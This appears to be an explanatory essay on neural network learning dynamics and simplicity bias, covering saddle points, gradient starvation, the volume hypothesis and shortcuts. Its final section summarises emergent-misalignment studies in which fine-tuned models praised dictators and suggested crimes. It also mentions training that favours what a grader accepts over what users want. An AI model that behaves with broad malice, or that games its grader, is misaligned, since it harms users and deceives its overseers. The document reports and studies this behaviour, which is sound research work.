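A one-layer linear model learns fastest at the start, but a linear network with more layers can start slowly, even though it still represents only linear rules. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by b and then by a, and should learn to multiply by s in total. With loss ½(s − ab)², the gradient is −b(s − ab) for a and −a(s − ab) for b. If a and b both start near zero, both gradients are tiny, so the weights barely change at first. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though moving in some directions would lower the loss.

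Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this calculation to deep linear networks with many inputs and outputs. The data then contain several patterns, each linking a combination of input features to a combination of output features with some strength s. Given standardised inputs and suitable starting weights, a two-layer network learns each pattern independently of the others. The learned strength u = ab follows

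τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the unit of time. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height after a time of (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀), with u₀ the starting value. Stronger patterns therefore come first.

When the two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and training starts at u₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the strong pattern after 1.3 units of time and half of the weak one after 3.5. It has learned 90% of the strong pattern by time 1.7 but does not reach 10% of the weak one until 2.4, and between those times the loss is on a plateau where it barely falls. Starting at u₀ = 0.000001 instead moves the halfway points to 2.5 and 6.9 and lengthens the plateau.

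The pauses matter because training has to stop at some point, and whatever a network has not learned by then is missing from the final model, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) note in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They calculated how long the first pause lasts in a class of nonlinear networks. If two layers start with weights of size ε, the pause grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but if three do, it grows in proportion to 1/ε, so starting weights a tenth as large make it ten times as long. They also found an exception to learning one pattern at a time in networks with a single output, which began learning the target's features together when the first pause ended, in proportions fixed by the data.

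Similar stages occur in other kinds of network. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) proved that a solution of a narrow network, even an imperfect one, reappears in any wider network as a point where the gradient is zero, usually a saddle. During a pause, the wide network behaves as if it had only a few working units, and it starts using more at each stage. In linear networks, the stages are separate because the patterns differ in strength. In some attention models, which are simplified relatives of language models, the stages come from random differences between the units' starting weights. The same networks can also learn without stages if their starting weights are different.

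Learning strong patterns first helps when the intended feature is the strong one. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a bright pixel, whose position revealed the digit, to images of handwritten digits. They compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that evens out the update so that a network learns weak patterns alongside strong ones. The network trained by gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer and ended up favouring it, while the one trained by Muon favoured the pixel. Gradient descent also did better on images without the pixel, but when the researchers made the pixel brighter in training, Muon did better on them. The pixel's brightness plays the same role as the proxy's size in the two-feature example.

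In another of their tests, a linear network had to learn one simple mapping that applied to every pairing of seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output. It saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Gradient descent found the shared mapping and got the unseen pairings right. A simplified version of Muon reached the same perfect training score by memorising each pairing. So the pauses can be useful, because they keep a network at simple solutions long enough to find structure that a faster method skips.

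### Gradient starvation

A strong feature can also keep a network from learning weaker ones at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation", after finding that features common in the training data slowed the learning of rarer ones.

This happens because, under the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5, so once a proxy has raised m to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to the update of every weight, including the intended feature's. The table of proxy sizes shows a related effect under squared error, where a stronger proxy leaves the intended feature with a smaller weight.

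*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature and z₂* the fully trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening one reduces the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens for two weakly linked features of unequal strength. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose output is approximately linear in its parameters.

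The experiments use ordinary networks. In one, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digits were coloured, and the colour mostly matched the label in training but mostly contradicted it in the test. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, where a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape could. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% to 90% of those in training.

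In a test on photographs of celebrities, a network had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. After standard training, it was right on 94.6% of test photographs overall but on only 40.4% of those of blond men. Adding a penalty on large outputs raised its accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered its overall accuracy to 91.6%. The training photographs evidently contained enough information for the network to do much better on blond men than it did after standard training.

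*Gradient Starvation* also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so almost no gradient is left for learning chess. According to the paper, the problem is that the network fails to learn chess, and using the arrows is harmless in itself. Starvation can be useful if the strong feature remains reliable after training, because it keeps the network from fitting weak patterns that are only noise.

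### What carries over to large networks

Researchers have extended the maximum-margin result furthest beyond linear models. *Position* (2026) describes work by Lyu and Li that extends it to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers after training error reached zero. But the norm in these theorems measures the size of the network's weights, and outside special cases nobody knows which rules a network can implement with small weights. Soudry and colleagues add that a nonlinear network can have many equally good maximum-margin solutions, so something else must determine which one gradient descent finds.

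Proofs that networks learn in stages mostly cover the beginning of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that when a common type of deep network leaves its first saddle by the fastest route, a single pattern dominates the weights of its later layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that deeper networks keep moving from saddle to saddle throughout training is still an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the stages in larger networks as entangled with noise and with effects that appear only when very many parameters change together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully established how the saddle picture relates to specialisation inside realistic transformers, the networks behind language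 models.

In the two linear results, the starting weights permanently affect the solution under squared error, but their influence fades under logistic loss. Large networks might behave either way. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the noise and finite step sizes of real training can erase traces of the starting weights that smooth, noiseless training might preserve. However, Yang and Park's language models differed when only the random seed changed, which is evidence that the erasure is often incomplete.

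Levine considers a one-dimensional version of a game in which a player should go to a coin but could learn to move right instead. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the way the game's inputs are encoded determines which rule training finds, whatever the starting weights. For nonlinear two-layer networks of finite width, the question is open, even with only two hidden units.

These calculations are also hard to apply to a language model, because someone first has to say what the competing features are and how strong each one is. Quintin Pope, in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, observes that the theory of nearly linear networks can rank functions by how easily a network learns them, but that concepts such as values or deception are very hard to express in its terms. In the two-feature example, the sizes were given as 1 and 3, but nobody knows the corresponding numbers for "what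 the user wants" and "what the grader accepts".

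## Simplicity bias in deep networks

Since nobody can list a language model's competing features and their sizes, many researchers rely on a broader prediction, that "neural networks prefer simple solutions". The evidence for this is strong in small networks. But researchers use at least five measures of simplicity, and which of two rules counts as simpler can depend on the measure.

### Five measures of simplicity

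A rule's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces its answers. No algorithm can compute it for every rule, so researchers write the answers as a string of zeros and ones and estimate how far the string can be compressed. If the rule is whether a number is odd, the answers alternate and the string compresses to almost nothing, while the answers for whether a number is prime have no such repeating pattern.

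A rule's volume is the share of parameter space in which the network computes that rule, or equivalently the chance that a network with random weights computes it. For a tiny network, researchers can estimate this by drawing random weights many times and counting how often the network computes the rule. For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at the trained weights, measure how far they can move in random directions before the network's behaviour changes by a set amount, and calculate the volume from those distances. They estimate the chance of drawing a near copy of Pythia 31M, a small language model, as 1 divided by a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Such estimates are useful mainly for comparing networks. Networks that had overfitted their training data, and so did badly on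 new data, had smaller volumes than those that had not.

The norm used in the linear examples is the easiest measure to compute, but two networks with identical behaviour can have different norms. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the norm but leaves every output the same.

Sensitivity measures how easily small changes to the input change a network's answer. A common measure is the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different answer. Researchers estimate it by searching a small box around each input in a sample.

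The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings compute the same function. It describes how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

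V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. A lower λ means that near-perfect settings are more plentiful, which counts as simpler. Levine gives two small examples. With one parameter and loss w², the permitted settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With two parameters and loss a²b², the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and λ is still 1/2. A bowl-shaped loss such as a² + b² would give 1. To estimate λ in a large network, researchers run gradient descent with added noise near the solution and measure how far the loss rises on average.

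### How "odd" and "prime" compare

"Odd" has a shorter description than "prime", but which rule is more sensitive to small changes in the input depends on how the network receives the numbers. If it receives each number from 0 to 31 as five binary digits, "odd" depends only on the last digit, so flipping one digit changes its answer in 20% of cases, compared with 39% for "prime". If it receives each number from 2 to 21 as a single quantity, the answer for "odd" changes at all 19 steps from one number to the next, and the answer for "prime" changes at 13.

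The norm can also favour either rule, depending on the features' sizes. If a linear model receives "odd" and "prime" as ready-made features of sizes 1 and 3, it needs a weight of 1 to use "odd" but only 1/3 to use "prime", so the "prime" rule has the smaller norm.

Volume and the learning coefficient can also rank two solutions differently, although the coefficient is defined in terms of volume. Suppose that, in some network, the parameter settings that compute "odd" to within a loss of ε have volume ε, and those that compute "prime" have volume 0.001√ε. At ε = 0.01, "odd" has 100 times the volume of "prime". But "prime" has the lower coefficient, and its volume is larger when ε is below 10⁻⁶.

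| Measure | "Odd" | "Prime" | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | repeating pattern | no repeating pattern | "odd" |
| Sensitivity, binary digits | 20% of flips | 39% of flips | "odd" |
| Sensitivity, single quantity | 19 of 19 steps | 13 of 19 steps | "prime" |
| Norm, features of sizes 1 and 3 | 1 | 1/3 | "prime" |
| Volume at ε = 0.01 (invented) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | "odd" |
| Learning coefficient (invented) | 1 | 1/2 | "prime" |

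In practice the measures agree more often than this table suggests. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) compared several of them on the same functions and found that they all correlated, though each missed some regularities that others detected. They write that it is an open question which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

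### The simplicity bound

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis also studied networks before any training. They wanted to know which functions come up when the weights are random, and they started from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. Applied to a network, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions, and the probability P(f) of drawing a function f obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

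Here K(f) is the estimated description length of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The upper bound on a function's probability therefore falls exponentially as its description gets longer.

The bound holds only if the map has a short description and many settings of the weights lead to the same function. Even then, the argument proves only that any bias networks have will take this form, not that they are biased. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can be rare, although functions found by random sampling usually lie close to that limit.

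To test whether real networks have the bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In a sample of ten billion random networks, some functions appeared many times, and all the frequent ones had low complexity. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. A curve fitted to the frequencies suggests that the probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

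Deep networks favor simple functions partly because a simple function can leave some of the network unused. Levine points out that if later layers don't use a unit's output, the weights leading into that unit can take any values without changing the network's output. Simple functions therefore tend to have more weight settings that compute them.

### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias in random networks to test whether it is related to how well trained networks predict. They used networks with a different kind of unit, in which a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more common. Each network had the same seven inputs, learned from 64 of the 128 input combinations, and then predicted the outputs for the other 64.

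As in the primes example, a rule chosen at random from those that fit the training data predicted no better than chance. Networks with a narrow spread of starting weights predicted simple target functions well. Networks with a spread eight times as wide also fit the training data perfectly but predicted simple targets much worse. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

The strength of the bias matters so much because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity near zero. In the networks with the wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as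 probable as the average function, but the complex ones outnumbered them by an even larger factor, and training did not compensate for this.

Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the functions learned in training would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network would compute a function of that complexity by the chance that the best such functions would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. A wider spread of starting weights also made the trained networks' predictions worse on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

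The strong simplicity bias that made some of the networks good at prediction also tended to keep them from finding the intended solution. In these networks, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the rule that had produced the data, much as a learner might settle on "odd" when the answer is "prime".

The 2025 experiments explain why networks with so many parameters generalise at all but, as Mingard and colleagues say, not why one good network does better than another. They expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to those present before training.

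### Volume or training dynamics

Researchers disagree about why gradient descent finds solutions that generalise well. The volume hypothesis holds that these solutions take up far more of parameter space than others, and that gradient descent lands in them for that reason. Other researchers think the path that training takes through parameter space also matters. If the volume hypothesis is right, the choice of architecture largely settles the outcome before training starts, but if the path matters, designers can also influence the outcome through the optimiser and the starting weights. The choice of optimiser made a difference in the tests where Muon and ordinary gradient descent ended up favouring different features.

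Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the largest comparison in favour of volume, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network up to a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using the same 10,000 training images but different starting weights each time, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They then estimated how often networks with random weights that fit the training data perfectly would give the same answers, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

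The 100 test images can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways, but a few dozen of these labellings accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same few dozen dominated the random sampling, and the probability of each usually differed between the two methods by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Other architectures, optimisers and datasets gave similar results.

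This is strong evidence that repeated runs agree on ordinary test cases, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because networks that get about 98 of 100 images right can disagree on only a few of them. Yang and Park's language models differed widely on unfamiliar examples.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that training has a large effect on accuracy on new images. They compared gradient descent with guess and check, a procedure that draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks found by guess and check averaged 82.8% on new images. Gradient descent averaged 83.6% with the starting weights that an earlier study had used to support the volume hypothesis, and 96.3% with standard starting weights.

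The earlier starting weights were so large that the network's outputs became extreme as soon as they were correct. This made the logistic loss almost zero and the gradients tiny, so training nearly stopped at the first solution that fit. The size of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer in these networks does not change any classification. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images.

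Extra width improved the networks found by gradient descent but not the random ones found by guess and check, so that benefit came from training. Extra depth made the random networks worse and either worsened or did not help the trained ones, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm. These results cover only very small training sets, because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. Random guesses on 16 yes-or-no questions are all correct once in 65,536 attempts on average, and on 32 questions about once in 4 billion.

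The amount of data may explain why the two sets of results differ. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examined training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1. The basic network had 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so the researchers estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations it has often visited, and they based the estimate on the number of visits to each combination.

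Across three architectures and two image datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. With little data, many poor solutions fit, and training has to avoid them. More data rules most of them out, so a typical network that fits is nearly as good as one found by gradient descent. This is consistent with the close agreement Mingard and colleagues saw with 10,000 images. Whether the trend continues in large language models is unknown, because even the largest training set in this experiment was tiny and the networks used an unusual kind of weight.

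The volume hypothesis has several versions. In the strongest, training picks solutions exactly in proportion to their share of parameter space, weighted by how well they fit. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which volume affects which separate region of good solutions training reaches, but not which solution it picks within that region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that training can favor a type of solution that has no large region, if it has enough small ones.

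The bigger limitation for the question of intended solutions is that these experiments test networks only on new images from the same source as the training images. Pakman and colleagues note that the training data alone do not determine what it means to generalise well, because that depends on the cases a network is later given. Even if the rules that pass such tests have a large volume, a designer who wanted "prime" could still get "odd".

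### Shortcuts in classifiers

Image classifiers provide many examples of what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcuts, simple rules that pass the usual tests but fail elsewhere. In a well-known case they describe, networks trained on ordinary photographs relied on texture more than shape. The networks classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant, whereas people see a cat. A network can recognise texture from small patches without relating distant parts of the picture, and in ordinary photographs texture is usually enough to identify the object.

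Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

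Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 30% of the scans from the first show pneumonia but only 1% of those from the second. A program could ignore the lungs, giving every scan from the first hospital the same score and every scan from the second a lower one. It would still rank a random pneumonia scan above a random healthy one 78% of the time, with ties broken at random. Simplicity is therefore only part of the explanation, because using the shortcut could also improve the program's performance, as with the doctors' ink.

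Constructed data can separate the two causes. Quintin Pope describes experiments from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* in which a very simple feature was sometimes wrong and a slightly more complex one was always right. The networks learned the simple feature and memorised the examples it got wrong. Pope continued the training for 2.5 million steps, with a penalty on large weights, and the networks never switched to the reliable feature. That feature would have fit every training example, so the score was not the reason they failed to learn it.

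This behaviour does not fit a preference for short descriptions. Suppose the simple feature gives the right label for 9,000 of 10,000 examples. Listing the 1,000 exceptions takes about 4,700 bits, so a learner that minimised description length would accept a much more complicated rule to avoid the list. Pope concludes that the simplicity bias of networks differs from a bias towards short programs, and that networks do not seem especially averse to memorising.

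Simple rules are especially suspect when the task is hard. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems such as vision took evolution millions of years and engineers decades, so they probably have no trivial solution. If a very simple network seems to solve such a problem, even on held-out data, it has most likely found a shortcut. This reverses the usual advice to prefer the simplest explanation, but only for problems that people have good reason to think are difficult.

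### When a less accurate solution wins

So far the simple rule has mostly matched the intended one on the training data. Singular learning theory predicts that Bayesian learning can favor a simpler solution over one that fits the data better. Bayesian learning weights each setting of the parameters by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data, then adds up the weights in each region.

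Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple solution that is slightly wrong with a complex one that is right. Let Δℓ be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower. After n examples, if smaller terms cancel, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

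Δλ · ln n − Δℓ · n

The first term is the simple solution's advantage from having more near-optimal settings, and it grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The second is the penalty for its errors, which grows in proportion to the amount of data. The simple solution is therefore favored at first, until there is enough data for the penalty to outweigh the advantage.

Suppose the simple solution has a learning coefficient 20 lower than the accurate one and an extra loss of 0.01 per example. After 1,000 examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is 138 − 10 = 128, so it is overwhelmingly preferred. The odds are even at about 19,800 examples. At 30,000, their logarithm is 206 − 300 = −94, and the accurate solution is overwhelmingly preferred. If the extra loss were ten times smaller, the simple solution would stay preferred for more than ten times as many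 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that this matters for training AI systems to follow human values. Such values involve many exceptions, unusual cases and fine distinctions, and a rule that ignores the rarest may be much simpler and only slightly less accurate. So even if developers wrote thousands of pages of guidance that the intended behaviour fit better than any other, training could still settle on a simplification. They add that developers often shrink finished models to run on phones or robots, which trades some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

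The same formula offers some reassurance, because enough data always favours the accurate solution if the data distinguish it from the alternative. How much data is enough depends on how often the distinguishing cases occur. A case that appears once in a million examples adds very little to the average loss, so a rule that gets it wrong can remain favoured for a long time. If no such case ever appears, Δℓ is zero and adding more such data does not help.

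Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the prediction needs testing in real networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others on small transformers. Each transformer saw a few examples of a linear rule and had to predict the next output. It could learn a general method that worked for any such rule, or memorise the particular rules in its training data. During training the transformers first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and later moved to memorising, which fit the training data better.

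The order matches the Bayesian prediction, with training steps taking the place of examples. But here only the simpler solution worked on new rules, and further training led the network away from it. A bias towards simplicity can therefore preserve or prevent the general solution, depending on the task.

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to larger models. According to Levine, estimates of the learning coefficient jump at points in training when new internal structure forms, and related estimates have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. It is still not known whether gradient descent generally selects solutions the way Bayesian learning would. Levine notes that even in the Bayesian case, where a lower coefficient goes with smaller errors on new data from the same source, the theory does not guarantee that the selected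 solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut.

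## What seems natural to designers and what is easy to learn

People who expect training to find the intended solution often reason that it is the natural way to do the task, so a network will find it too. They rarely estimate learning coefficients first. A rule can be natural in three senses. It can be short to state in a human language, it can be the way most people would do the task, or it can be easy for a particular network and training method to learn, meaning that gradient descent reaches it in a practical number of steps from where the network starts. Only the third affects which rule training finds, so the argument works only if being short or common is good evidence that a rule is easy to learn.

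A rule can be short to state but nearly impossible to learn. For example, a lamp on a panel of 30 switches might light when an odd number of certain switches are on. A small network can represent this rule. But a guess that includes all the right switches except one is correct on exactly half of the possible settings, the same as a coin toss, so gradient descent gets no signal that the guess is nearly right. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) found in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that networks learned such rules for a few switches but did no better than chance at around 30.

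### Addition by rotation

Networks also learn methods that hardly anyone would think of. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so with seven numbers, 0 to 6, the sum 5 + 4 gives 2. The obvious method is to add and then subtract 7 if the result is 7 or more. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the same task with 113 numbers, 0 to 112, and worked out its method from its weights. The network had learned to turn each number into a rotation and to combine the rotations with trigonometric identities.

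With seven numbers, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes an angle of 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 becomes 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities for the sum of two angles then give

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

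These correspond to an angle of about 102.9 degrees, or two units, so the answer is 2. The network never has to subtract 7, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours also score well, so the network repeats the calculation with faster rotations and adds up the scores. With seven numbers and two speeds, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

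| Candidate | One turn per 7 units | Two turns per 7 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding the second speed widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, any single speed gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five speeds.

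This method looks strange partly because people start from ordinary addition, which the network didn't have. It received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. Rotation was easy to implement for a network made of multiplications and sums and trained with a penalty on large weights. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, which took about 1,400 passes, and became accurate on the others only after roughly 10,000. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes other small networks that use a different method, averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines.

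The rotation method gives the right answer for every pair, so it satisfies a designer who only wants correct sums. The example counts against predicting a network's method from what seems obvious, but it does not show that an unfamiliar method will produce unintended behavior.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In image classification, an unfamiliar method can lead to behaviour nobody wants. Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that do predict the right label, and that networks use them because they help. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the pixels can reverse what they indicate. Many researchers had instead regarded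 the misclassifications as a defect that better training would remove.

Their test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They slightly altered the pixels of each training photograph until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the photographs were mislabelled. A new network trained on this set was right on 63% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. In a stricter version, they gave every class the label of the next class, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would have been wrong every time. A network trained on this version was still right on 44%. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

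Later work narrowed the claim. Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations that fooled a network but contained no pattern another network could learn from, so some of these failures are simply errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the invisible, non-robust features, though easy to learn and useful for a network trained to classify, were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as to fill in hidden parts of an image.

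The designers trained the network to label animals accurately, and the faint patterns improved its accuracy. Training did not steer it away from those patterns just because people classify animals by shape, or because "look at the shape" is short to state. Designers who want a network to rely on what people see have to build that into the training, for instance by including photographs altered to cause wrong labels.

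### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Because language models learn from human writing, the rules they learn easily might be closer to those that seem obvious to people, but a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues gives reason for caution. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The shortest description of what the model should learn is "write insecure code". But the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such responses as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

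Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither caused the misalignment, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Since the teaching examples contained much the same code as the original insecure examples, the difference apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. This result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

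Betley and colleagues discovered the result by accident. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) attributes the surprise to the difference between the words people use for the training task, such as "producing insecure code", and those they use for the effect, such as "being generally evil". The network may still represent the two similarly.

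At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than the 6,000 written examples, which could have contained many subtle signs of a malicious author. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

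Several experiments suggest that a model can learn the narrow rule, but that it is harder to learn than the broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues got a model to give bad advice in only one field by penalising changes to its answers elsewhere. The broad solution still reached a lower training loss with smaller changes to the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a run that fit the narrow data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a strong example.

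Blocking the broad solution gives similar evidence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a few internal features that controlled the misalignment and penalized fine-tuning for strengthening them. At one setting, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% but reduced the model's success at the narrow task, giving bad advice in one field, by only about 4%. So the network can learn nearly all of the narrow behaviour with little of the broad misalignment. But with much longer training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features. Although the narrow rule is more natural to humans, keeping gradient descent near it took a constant penalty.

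Researchers still disagree about why the broad solution is easy to learn. Nadaf took a model before any harmful fine-tuning and gave it the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar for code, medicine, finance and sport. Removing these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. This fits the idea that the model learns what kind of person would give such answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it does not separate the two behaviours as well as the penalty did.

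Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that fine-tuning changes the model's persona. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, questions nearer the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They also rewrote the data, turning insecure code into coding advice and bad medical advice into code. Averaged over all the rewritten data, code produced about half as much misalignment as advice. These results show that misalignment spreads to questions that are similar to the training data in the original model's internal representation. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the effect, because the distances indicate which questions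 will be affected most, not whether fine-tuning will make the model malicious. The correlation also compares averages over groups of questions, at whichever layer gave the best result.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice does not always cause broad misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Five showed almost no broad misalignment, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The comparison between narrow and broad rules is more reliable than any particular rate.

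### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

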